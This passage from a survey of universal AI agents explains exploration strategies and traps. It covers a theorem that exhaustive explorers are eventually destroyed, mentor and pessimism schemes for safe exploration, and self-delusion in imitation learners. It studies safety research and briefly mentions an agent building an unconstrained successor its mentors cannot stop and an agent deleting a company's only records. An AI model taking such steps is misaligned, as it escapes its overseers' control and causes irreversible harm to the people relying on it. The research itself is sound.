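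Inq can abandon an expedition at any step, so it very rarely finishes a long one. To finish an expedition of m steps, it has to choose that expedition m times in a row. At the highest allowed probability, that happens once in 144 attempts for two steps, once in 46,656 for three, and about once in 10³⁰ for ten. Other expeditions may include some of the same actions, which makes the full sequence more likely, but a discovery that needs a long and precise sequence could still take longer than any real agent will exist.

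### Exploring without a model of the world

All these agents forecast percepts and plan with the forecasts. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that does neither. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. Its Bayesian mixture is over ways of predicting this total, rather than over environments. With a fixed probability τ, AIQI picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted total.

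The total for step t is only known H steps later. AIQI therefore rotates through N separate predictors, with N at least as large as H, so that each receives the result of its last forecast before it makes another.

The guarantee is strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which means that with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays at or below ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a random action at most once in 10,000 steps and requires a horizon H of at least 917 steps and a rotation of at least 1,307 predictors. The gap need not shrink to zero, because the random actions never stop.

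AIQI explores at random. In the environment where "down" is rewarded only after 29 consecutive choices, random actions alone would produce such a run with a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁵. The proof still holds because it doesn't require the agent to learn within a fixed time, but the bound on the agent's errors contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the untried sequence. Kim and Lee suggest combining AIQI with better exploration, such as knowledge-seeking.

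They also need the mixture to contain the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards, an assumption that AIXI does not need. That distribution depends on AIQI's behavior, which in turn depends on the mixture. This is the grain-of-truth problem. One known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device.

AIQI makes worse use of other agents' data than AIXI does. Suppose that opening a door and then entering leads to a lasting reward of 1, while staying always gives 0.5. If the recorded agent usually opened the door and then walked away, AIQI learns that opening is worth little, because it bases its forecasts on what followed opening in the record. It would stay, even though the record contains everything needed to work out the better plan. Kim and Lee prove that such failures can occur even when some other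 policy would learn to act optimally from the same data.

### Five agents at one panel

When p is 0.005 and γ is 0.99, AIXI never presses B. The other agents all do, but at very different times:

| Agent | Asymptotic optimality | First press of B | Loss if B is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None of the three kinds | Never | 0 |
| BayesExp, threshold 1/t | Weak | Step 32 | Up to 172 |
| Thompson sampling, stretches of 459 steps | In mean | After about 91,000 steps on average | About 230 |
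| Inq, η = 1 | Strong | Within 32 steps on average | 0.5, plus a little as old expeditions die out |
| AIQI, τ = 0.0001 | Strong, to within ε | After about 20,000 steps on average | 0.5 every 20,000 steps, for ever |

Pressing B has an expected information gain of 0.0315. BayesExp's threshold falls below that at step 32, which starts a burst of exploration lasting 345 steps. One press shows whether B is good, so the agent has no preference among actions for the rest of the burst, and at worst it keeps pressing B. Inq's one-step expedition alone gives it about a 3% chance of pressing B at every step. Thompson sampling has to draw the hypothesis "B is good", which takes 200 draws on average. It then acts on that hypothesis for a whole stretch, even if the first press gives no reward. If AIQI's first estimates favor A, it presses B only by chance.

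Each of the other agents is making a mistake according to AIXI's beliefs. An agent that never misses a good B incurs the losses in the last column.

### Trials in a maze

John Aslanides wrote software for running such agents and described it in *AIXIjs* (2017). Aslanides and colleagues used it to compare the agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent loses 1 for walking on an ordinary tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It sees only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls, so it has to step on the dispenser to find it. An agent that knew where the dispenser was would go there and stay, earning an average of 75 per step.

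The agents were approximations that planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. Some knew the maze and had to find only the dispenser, which left at most 100 hypotheses. Others used a broader model in which every tile was uncertain. The results are averages over 50 runs.

The approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either model. With the broader model, it explored more of the maze and earned more reward, because it expected more to be worth finding. In one example on a 20-by-20 grid, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one, much as the good enough effect would suggest.

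The knowledge-seekers behaved as the theory predicts. In the known maze, an agent that had found the dispenser had nothing left to learn, and the dispenser's random rewards were the only remaining source of surprise. The entropy-seekers stayed there to observe them, while the information-seeker kept moving. With the broader model, the information-seeker explored considerably more than the entropy-seekers. In one illustrated run, it had found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

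Thompson sampling earned less reward than AIXI, despite its better guarantee. It searched slowly because it would pick a tile, go there and wait. If the tile was more than six steps away, the reward was beyond the planning range and the agent moved aimlessly. The difference narrowed when both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, since planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with all of them.

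Cohen and colleagues later added Inq to the software. On the small grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which more often picked tiles beyond its planning range.

These trials provide little evidence about the guarantees, which apply in the limit of infinite time and perfect planning. At γ = 0.99, the next six steps carry less than 6% of the discounted weight, so the planner rather than the exploration rule may determine which agent wins. The mazes also favor any agent that seeks out new tiles. The trials do show that an agent with a better asymptotic guarantee does not necessarily earn a higher reward within a few hundred steps.

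### Does AIXI already contain curiosity?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI needs no added drive to explore. They claim that its decision criterion is mathematically equivalent to that of active inference, and that AIXI therefore already has both curiosity and a drive to gain control.

Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An agent has a model of how its observations arise, and free energy measures how badly the model fits them. The agent revises its model to reduce free energy and chooses actions that it expects to keep free energy low. In the versions that Hayashi and Takahashi refer to, this leads the agent both to seek preferred outcomes and to reduce its uncertainty.

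Empowerment measures control. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what follows, where mutual information is the average amount that the outcome reveals about the action. On an open tile of the maze, the five actions (four moves and standing still) lead to five different places, so the empowerment over one step is ln 5, or 1.61. In a dead end, the agent can only leave or stay, and it is ln 2, or 0.69. To calculate mutual information, one needs the probability of each action given the outcome. Variational empowerment replaces this probability with a learned guess, which gives a lower bound:

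```
variational empowerment = mutual information − average KL( true probability ‖ guess )
```

Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions. They replace the true probability with AIXI's optimal policy, π*, and the guess with Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions, ζ (zeta). As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the KL term goes to zero. They conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment.

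The conclusion does not follow. When the KL term vanishes, the lower bound equals the mutual information, but the mutual information itself need not rise. An agent with a single button can predict its own actions perfectly and has no control over anything. The substitution also removes the maximization from the definition. Empowerment is the mutual information under the action distribution that maximizes it, whereas π* maximizes reward. On a panel where button B gives a reward of 1 and button A gives 0.5, AIXI always presses B once it has learned these rewards. Because its action never varies, the mutual information between action and outcome is zero. The panel's empowerment is ln 2, which an agent reaches by pressing both buttons equally often.

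The KL term is not part of the original Self-AIXI either. Hayashi and Takahashi add it with a coefficient λ (lambda), and setting λ to zero recovers the original. Their rule for choosing an action a is to maximize

```
Q(a) − λ · ln[ π*(a) / ζ(a) ]
```

where Q(a) is the estimated value of the action. They intend the second term to draw the agent toward π*. With a positive λ, it does the reverse. If ζ gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and π* gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the first action loses 0.59λ and the second gains 1.61λ. Their appendix at one point gives λ as negative, which would correct the direction but contradicts the main text. In either case, the agent would have to know π*, which is the policy it is trying to learn.

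The link to free energy has similar gaps. The quantity that Hayashi and Takahashi call AIXI's objective is the average of −ln p(a), where p gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values. This average is the entropy of p, which is constant once the values are fixed, so there is no action left to choose. Their free energy compares a true distribution over actions and outcomes with a model q, and they minimize it by adjusting q, which improves the model's predictions but does not select an action. They also split the free energy into two terms, one with q's probability of the outcome given the action and the other with its probability of the action given the outcome. Any one factorization of a joint distribution contains only one of these probabilities, but the empowerment term comes from using both.

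Some of Hayashi and Takahashi's background claims are also doubtful. They write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it assigns a nonzero prior weight, but Orseau's result rules this out. They also rely on an earlier proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance, but Kim and Lee point out that this proof makes unjustified assumptions.

An example shows how AIXI differs from an agent with these drives. Suppose that button A always gives a reward of 0.5, and a door leads to a room with 100 buttons, each of which lights a different lamp and gives a reward of 0.49. The agent knows the rewards but not which button lights which lamp. It could learn a lot in the room, where its empowerment for a single press is ln 100, or about 4.6. AIXI stays with A. If one of the lamps might bring a reward of 1, AIXI might go in, but only because of that reward. Hayashi and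 Takahashi describe a similar choice between two regions with the same short-term reward, where an agent driven purely by reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the region with more control. AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is driven purely by reward.

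## Why exploring everything can destroy an agent

The guarantees for exploring agents do not count past mistakes. In an environment where some mistakes are permanent, exploring enough to qualify for such a guarantee can destroy the agent.

### Traps, and the assumption that removes them

A trap is a situation after which the agent can never get the rewards it could have had. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap in terms of regret, which is the agent's loss compared with the best policy. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret keeps growing in proportion to time, whatever it does.

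Textbook reinforcement learning mostly excludes traps by assuming ergodicity, meaning that from any state, some policy reaches any other state with probability 1. Other results assume the experimenter can reset the agent after each episode, so mistakes don't carry over to the next. Surgery meets neither condition, unlike a computer game, which can meet either. Even in an ergodic environment, recovering from a mistake can take arbitrarily long. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards 1,000 or more steps away carry only 0.004% of the weight, so a mistake that takes 1,000 steps to undo is almost as bad as a trap.

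Suppose that on the two-button panel, a bad B breaks the panel, and neither button ever gives a reward again. A good B still gives 1 and A still gives 0.5. The agent has T steps and first presses B at step τ (tau). Until then, it sees the same rewards whether B is good or bad, so it cannot choose a different τ for each case. Compared with the best policy, it loses at least

```
if B is good:   0.5 · (τ − 1)
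if B is bad:    0.5 · (T − τ + 1)
sum:            0.5 · T
```

The sum is the same for every τ. An agent that never presses B also loses 0.5 · T in total across the two cases, all of it when B is good. Choosing τ at random averages these outcomes, so the expected total is still 0.5 · T. Over a million steps that total is 500,000, so every learner has an expected loss of at least 250,000 in one of the two cases. If a bad B did no lasting harm, a single press would show whether B is good, with a loss of only 0.5.

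Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in trap-free environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

### The destruction theorem

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret, but it is still dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the true environment meets one further assumption, then with probability 1 the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

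Cohen and colleagues leave the meaning of "destroyed" open because the proof works for any event that an agent's history can record. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. An agent is "incapacitated" if destruction has become inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering some recognizable kind of situation in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that nothing the agent does can cause it any more.

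A chess program could never destroy itself, so "incapacitated" hardly describes it. But a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would lose most other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues mention that psychiatric hospitals have to treat even a pen as a danger.

The further assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not at nearly every step forever.

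The main step of the proof is the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose a strongly optimal agent completes some computable plan only n times in a recognizable situation that keeps recurring. A second computable environment is identical to the true one until the agent has completed the plan there n + 1 times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never reaches n + 1 completions, so it receives the same percepts in both environments and acts the same way.

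If the plan has only one step, the agent is repeatedly one action away from a value of 1 in the second environment. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal in the second environment, which contradicts its guarantee. For a plan of m steps, applying the same argument to the first m − 1 steps shows that the agent completes them infinitely often. It is then repeatedly one action away from heaven, and the same contradiction follows. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often.

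One of those plans may destroy the agent. If it does so with probability at least ε on each attempt, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε at 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000.

Nearly the same result applies to weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that arise in a fraction of steps that does not shrink to zero. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even in environments where heaven can be reached.

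The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Inq, for example, very rarely finishes a long expedition, so its useful life could end long before it fell into a complicated trap. The theorem also applies only to agents with a guarantee for *every* computable environment. AIXI has no such guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to it, but a bad prior can still lead it straight into a trap.

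### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The rest of the time it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy by doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided its horizon is bounded.

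The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but its policy must be among Mentee's hypotheses, and people must be able to trust the mentor to avoid traps. Avoiding traps is easier for a human than watching the agent and blocking its dangerous actions. A mentor may avoid a complicated, disastrous sequence of actions because it would never occur to them, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent begins that sequence.

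Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever once entered. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The three agents without a mentor explored until they fell into traps. Mentee had a large advantage over them because it could rely on a mentor that already knew where the traps were.

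Mentee explores safely, but it can still fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting. Parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to test.

### What an adviser's choices reveal

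Kosoy's agent can beat its human adviser by a wider margin. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the adviser, and it sees what the adviser does and what follows. Kosoy assumes that the adviser is "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it takes the best long-term action with a probability above some ε. An adviser that chooses among safe actions at random can qualify, so an agent that always delegated might do badly.

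The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. As in Thompson sampling, it draws one and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. But it takes an action itself only if the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded. Otherwise, it delegates the action to the adviser.

On the panel that B may break, a sane adviser never presses B if it is bad, but presses it each time with probability above ε if it is good. If ε is 0.05 and the adviser presses A 90 times in a row, the odds that B is good fall by a factor of more than 100. If the adviser presses B once, the agent knows that B is safe. The agent can therefore learn about B by watching the adviser, without risking the panel.

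Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of all the reward at stake, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the lost share to a tenth of its previous value and requires ten times as many delegations. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, not just against the adviser. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

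Passive data are worth more than active trials here, unlike in the combination lock, where a log of someone else's attempts was a poor substitute for the learner's own. The agent loses at most 45 units of reward by watching 90 presses of A, but it loses all later reward if it presses a bad B. Others have often made such mistakes already, and the agent can learn from records of them, as a reader can learn about a crash from an accident report.

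If nobody has made the mistake, the record is harder to interpret, since people may avoid an action because it is fatal or because they never thought of it. The 90 presses of A in the panel example are evidence against B only because a sane adviser would sometimes press B if it were good. Records made by careful people also contain few disasters, and the passive networks in the Atari experiment often overrated actions that were rare in their data. An agent that made this error near a trap might have no chance to correct it.

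### Assuming the worst about anything new

A pessimistic agent errs toward caution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that lists its hypotheses about the environment, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the list. Such an agent would rarely explore, so it also hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every action has a worst-case value of zero. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

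It also tends to respect precedent. Let E be any event that has not happened yet. The agent's hypotheses include a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and gives a reward of 0 for ever afterward. As with the twins in the dogmatic prior, experience cannot count against this one until E happens, but here the twin protects the agent. If β is high enough, the twin stays on the list, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or hands over. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

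```
(1 − β) / (prior weight of the twin)
```

The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but a program must be able to detect it within the limits set for the agent's hypotheses. The designers must also trust the mentor not to cause E. If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, the list must cover all but a hundred-millionth of the agent's belief to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the general agent is intractable.

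Another of their results shows a gap in this protection. Suppose a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it takes heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing whether the coin is fair will eventually be 99% sure that it is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take the action that makes the observer 99% sure, so the mentor probably will. So the agent can set up an unprecedented event that the mentor then unknowingly completes.

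In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar caution without a worst-case rule. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows a reward of −L. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever lowers a plan's value from 1 to about −1. Once the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over. The universal prior gives some weight to worlds in which disaster begins the first time an event E happens, and more weight if a short program can recognize E. If that program has K(E) bits and L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent more conservative.

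Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the mentors' share of control falls slowly. Under the schedule in the proof, with γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

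The agent also avoids beneficial events that its mentors could not bring about themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

A small simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent can lose by being cautious. Agents chose between two buttons that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 button sometimes gave −1,000. The worst-case agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. Instead, it maximized its expected reward in whichever kind of world, risky or safe, was worse for it. None of the agents had a mentor.

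| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the worst-case agent matched the Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's median regret equaled the loss from pressing the worse button 99 times. Caution did not prevent every catastrophe, because an agent with nobody to ask must press the buttons to find out which one is dangerous.

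### Knowing when a situation is new

An agent in a small environment could ask for help once in every state, but in the real world it hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so it would be asking almost constantly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if there were no danger.

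*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The agent predicts what the mentor would do. It acts on the prediction if the mentor has already taken that action in a similar state, and otherwise asks the mentor. This relies on local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks.

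The mentor may be imperfect, since the agent only has to do nearly as well as the mentor would have done from the same start. The agent's total loss and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, but only slightly more slowly when describing a state takes many numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when one number describes a state, and about 530,000 when it takes ten. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built.

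AIXI Labs, an AI safety organization that announced its launch in 2026, focuses its research on this problem. Its founders write that textbook ergodicity assumptions ignore catastrophic traps. They want to know how to teach an agent to act competently for people without corrupting the teaching. They think this question "hinges on generalization around traps". They plan to develop the cautious variants of AIXI that Michael Cohen has studied and adapt them to agents built on language models.

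A commenter on the announcement doubts that AIXI is the right starting point. The commenter argues that, in practice, developers use reward to signal the behavior they want and train in short episodes where they can judge that behavior fairly easily. Short episodes with resets keep many mistakes from lasting during training, but if an agent later deletes a company's only copy of its records, a reset cannot restore them.

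## How a trained predictor can be made to act and explore

A language model is first trained to predict recorded text. The simplest way to turn it into an agent is to have it predict what a competent person would do next, carry out that action, and add the result to its input. Whether this works depends largely on what the people in the records knew when they acted.

### When an imitator takes its own actions as evidence

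Suppose a demonstrator knows whether button B is good and always presses the better button. The records cover many panels, and B is good on 30% of them, but the records do not include what the demonstrator knew. A predictor trained on these records gives B a probability of 0.3 for the first press. If the demonstrator presses A, the predictor correctly predicts A at every later step, because a demonstrator who presses A must know that B is bad.

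When the predictor acts by sampling from its own forecasts, it presses A with probability 0.7. Its input then looks like a record of a demonstrator who pressed A, so it keeps pressing A, even on panels where B is good. With probability 0.3 it presses B and then forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty, although B is bad on 70% of panels. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion.

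Let θ (theta) stand for what the demonstrator knew. It influences both the demonstrator's actions and the rewards, so it is a confounder, and the correct update depends on who chose the action:

```
the demonstrator acted:   P(θ | a, o)      ∝  P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
the imitator acted:       P(θ | do(a), o)  ∝  P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)
```

An action by someone who knows θ is evidence about θ, which is the reason for the factor P(a | θ). An imitator that doesn't know θ learns nothing about it from its own choice, so that factor must be removed. On the panel, p then stays at 0.3 after each press of A. The imitator presses B with probability 0.3 at every step until it learns what B gives, which takes 3.3 steps on average.

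Ortega and colleagues also describe a noisier case with five buttons. The best one gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best button presses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One press by the imitator changes the odds that the pressed button, rather than some other particular button, is the best:

| Result of the press | Counting the press as evidence | Counting only the result |
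|---|---|---|
| Reward | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| No reward | Odds × 2 | Odds ÷ 3 |

An imitator that counts its own presses as evidence therefore becomes more confident in a button each time the button fails. After one unrewarded press, the probability that the button is best should fall from 20% to 8%, but this imitator raises it to 33%.

In one simulated run, such an imitator pressed button 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received five rewards, about as many as a bad button should give. Under the stated probabilities, those results make button 3 about 20,000 times less likely than an untried button to be the best. Also counting the imitator's own presses as evidence makes button 3 about 30 billion times more likely to be the best. In three other runs, imitators that counted only the results tried several buttons and eventually pressed mostly the best one. The printed runs may come from a more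 reliable expert than the one described, because an imitator of an expert who is right 60% of the time would rarely press the same button 18 times in a row, as happened in the first run.

### Updating on observations only

AIXI avoids self-delusion because its hypotheses assign no probability to actions, so only percepts can change their weights. A sequence model that treats every token alike also treats its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers, no matter how often the customer corrects it to tacos. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a simulated stock trader with the same problem. The real trader bought on private information, so purchases in the records usually preceded profits. The simulated trader lacks that information but still predicts a profit from whatever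 it does.

The same error can occur in systems that train a model to predict actions from the total reward that followed, then request a high total. In the panel records, only good B buttons give a reward of 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 presses B even if B is good on just one panel in a thousand. The user chose the requested reward, but the model uses it as evidence that B is good on the current panel.

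According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the error is small when most of the evidence about θ comes from the environment's responses and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. If a label on the panel showed whether B was good, the imitator could read it and copy the demonstrator safely.

Without such a label, the imitator must learn not to treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, and its action goes into the history. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training penalizes the learner for giving that action a low probability. Over many tasks, the learner comes to imitate the expert from histories that its own uninformed actions produced.

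This requires an expert who can answer during training. Ortega and colleagues consider the general problem open when the imitator has only a fixed set of demonstrations, and more demonstrations would not solve it. In the panel example, the demonstrator never presses a bad B, so the demonstrations never show what a bad B gives. The imitator needs that information from another source to learn from its own press.

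### A universal imitator

Five years later, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) based a universal agent on observation-only updating and defined it without a reward. The agent starts from a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that generate whole transcripts of the agent's actions and the world's responses. Only the responses change the programs' weights. To act, the agent samples a program according to the current weights and does what that program would do next.

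The world's responses alone cannot determine how the agent should act. Suppose two programs predict the same result for each button, but one presses A and the other presses B. No reward can favor one program over the other, so the agent also needs to see some actions that it did not choose. In Ortega's protocol, the agent fills each action slot in the transcript with probability ρ, and otherwise the world fills it. The agent must settle on a forecast before it knows who will fill the slot.

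The target is whatever the world would have written in the agent's slots. Let μ be the program that generates the world's text, with prior weight w(μ), and suppose ρ is the same for every slot. Adding up the KL divergence between the target and the agent's distribution over all of the agent's slots gives

```
total expected divergence  ≤  ρ/(1 − ρ) · ln( 1 / w(μ) )
```

The logarithm is the usual bound on Solomonoff induction's errors, applied here to the text that the world writes. Because the draw is independent of what the world would have written, the slots the world fills are a fair sample of those the agent has to fill. The ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) converts errors on the world's slots into errors on the agent's. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe and ρ is one half, an agent copying a deterministic rule makes at most 693 mistakes on average, however long it acts. If the agent fills 99% of the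 slots, the bound rises to about 68,600. The bound also covers prompts that first appear late in the transcript, so memorizing earlier answers would not be enough to meet it.

None of this guarantees that the agent will explore. The agent learns to experiment if the world's text comes from a careful experimenter, but if the world always writes "press A", it learns to press A and meets the bound without discovering what B gives. Ortega notes that an agent can separate rival hypotheses only by choosing actions for which the hypotheses predict different outcomes, but the agent's rule does not make it seek out such actions. He also states that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

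The random draw is also a strict condition. The bound can fail if the world reveals its easy answers more often than its hard ones, or if the transcript shows whose turn it is. A chat assistant's input normally marks the assistant's turn, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to how people use language models.

### Copying a learner instead of an expert

Expert demonstrations teach little about exploration because the expert already knows where to go. A record of a beginner learning the task includes the failures, the discovery and the improvement that followed. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on such records.

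"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" trained a transformer on the complete learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, run from scratch on many tasks. The transformer learned to predict each action in a history from the observations, actions and rewards of the preceding episodes. Because actions improve over the course of a history, accurate prediction requires the model to work out how the learner would improve next. On a new task, the transformer's parameters stayed fixed, and it learned only from the growing record of its own attempts, which is called in-context learning.

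One test used an invisible key and an invisible door in a room of 9 by 9 squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding the key and another for then reaching the door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements. The distilled model explored new arrangements and came close to the best possible performance. In most of the settings Laskin and colleagues tried, a model trained the same way on expert records failed to explore. In a ten-button bandit, rewards came mostly from odd-numbered buttons in training and mostly from even-numbered ones in the test. The distilled model still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it had learned more than a preference for odd numbers.

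The transformer can also learn faster than the algorithm it imitates. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a learning history, the transformer learned to improve in larger steps. The original algorithms still performed slightly better in the end, but they needed a separately trained network for each task.

The input has to be long enough to show the original learner improving. In the key-and-door task, the model needed two to four episodes of history to learn nearly optimally. A short input may also bring back some self-delusion. The original learner's skill comes from its whole past, so if the input contains only the last few steps, the recorded actions depend on knowledge that the input leaves out.

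Later work has concentrated on the training histories. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting these histories can require thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to learn in context can fade as training continues. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) applies the method to continuous control, such as moving simulated robot joints. It finds that histories that are too sparse destabilize learning, and ones that are too dense greatly increase the computation required. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of tasks that change over time, calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable". If rewards change partway through the training histories, a model may learn to readjust when rewards change in use. If the histories come from weak or noisy learners, it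 may be unclear what the model should copy.

### Predicting the best action

Algorithm Distillation needs another agent's exploration to copy. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) got a model to explore without training it to predict an explorer's decisions. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a set of past interactions with a task, which may be random, and learns to predict the best action in that task. During training, someone who knows the task supplies that action.

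When the interactions don't reveal the best action, a good predictor has to spread its probability over several candidates. Let D be the interactions so far, τ a possible task and π*_τ the best policy in that task. The ideal prediction is

```
P(best action is a | D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a)
```

Sampling from this distribution is the same as drawing a task according to its current probability and taking that task's best action. This is called posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. If DPT trains on panels where B is good 30% of the time, it presses B with probability 0.3 at each step until it has seen B's reward. The exploration comes from sampling, since a model that always took the most probable action would never press B.

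Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under strong assumptions. The model must fit its training distribution exactly, and in tasks with several steps its input must also include the states visited and actions taken so far in the current episode. The recorded actions must depend only on the recorded history, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Otherwise the model would learn to treat actions as evidence about the task, as the panel imitator does. When this condition holds, the ideal model is the same whether the training record comes from a random policy or a learning algorithm. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a broader framework that includes DPT as a special case.

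DPT matched standard exploration algorithms on bandits with five buttons. Lee and colleagues then tried it on bandits whose rewards followed a linear pattern across the buttons. The training interactions came from Thompson sampling that did not use the pattern, but DPT learned to exploit it. DPT clearly outperformed the algorithm that had supplied its data and came close to one that was given the pattern in advance.

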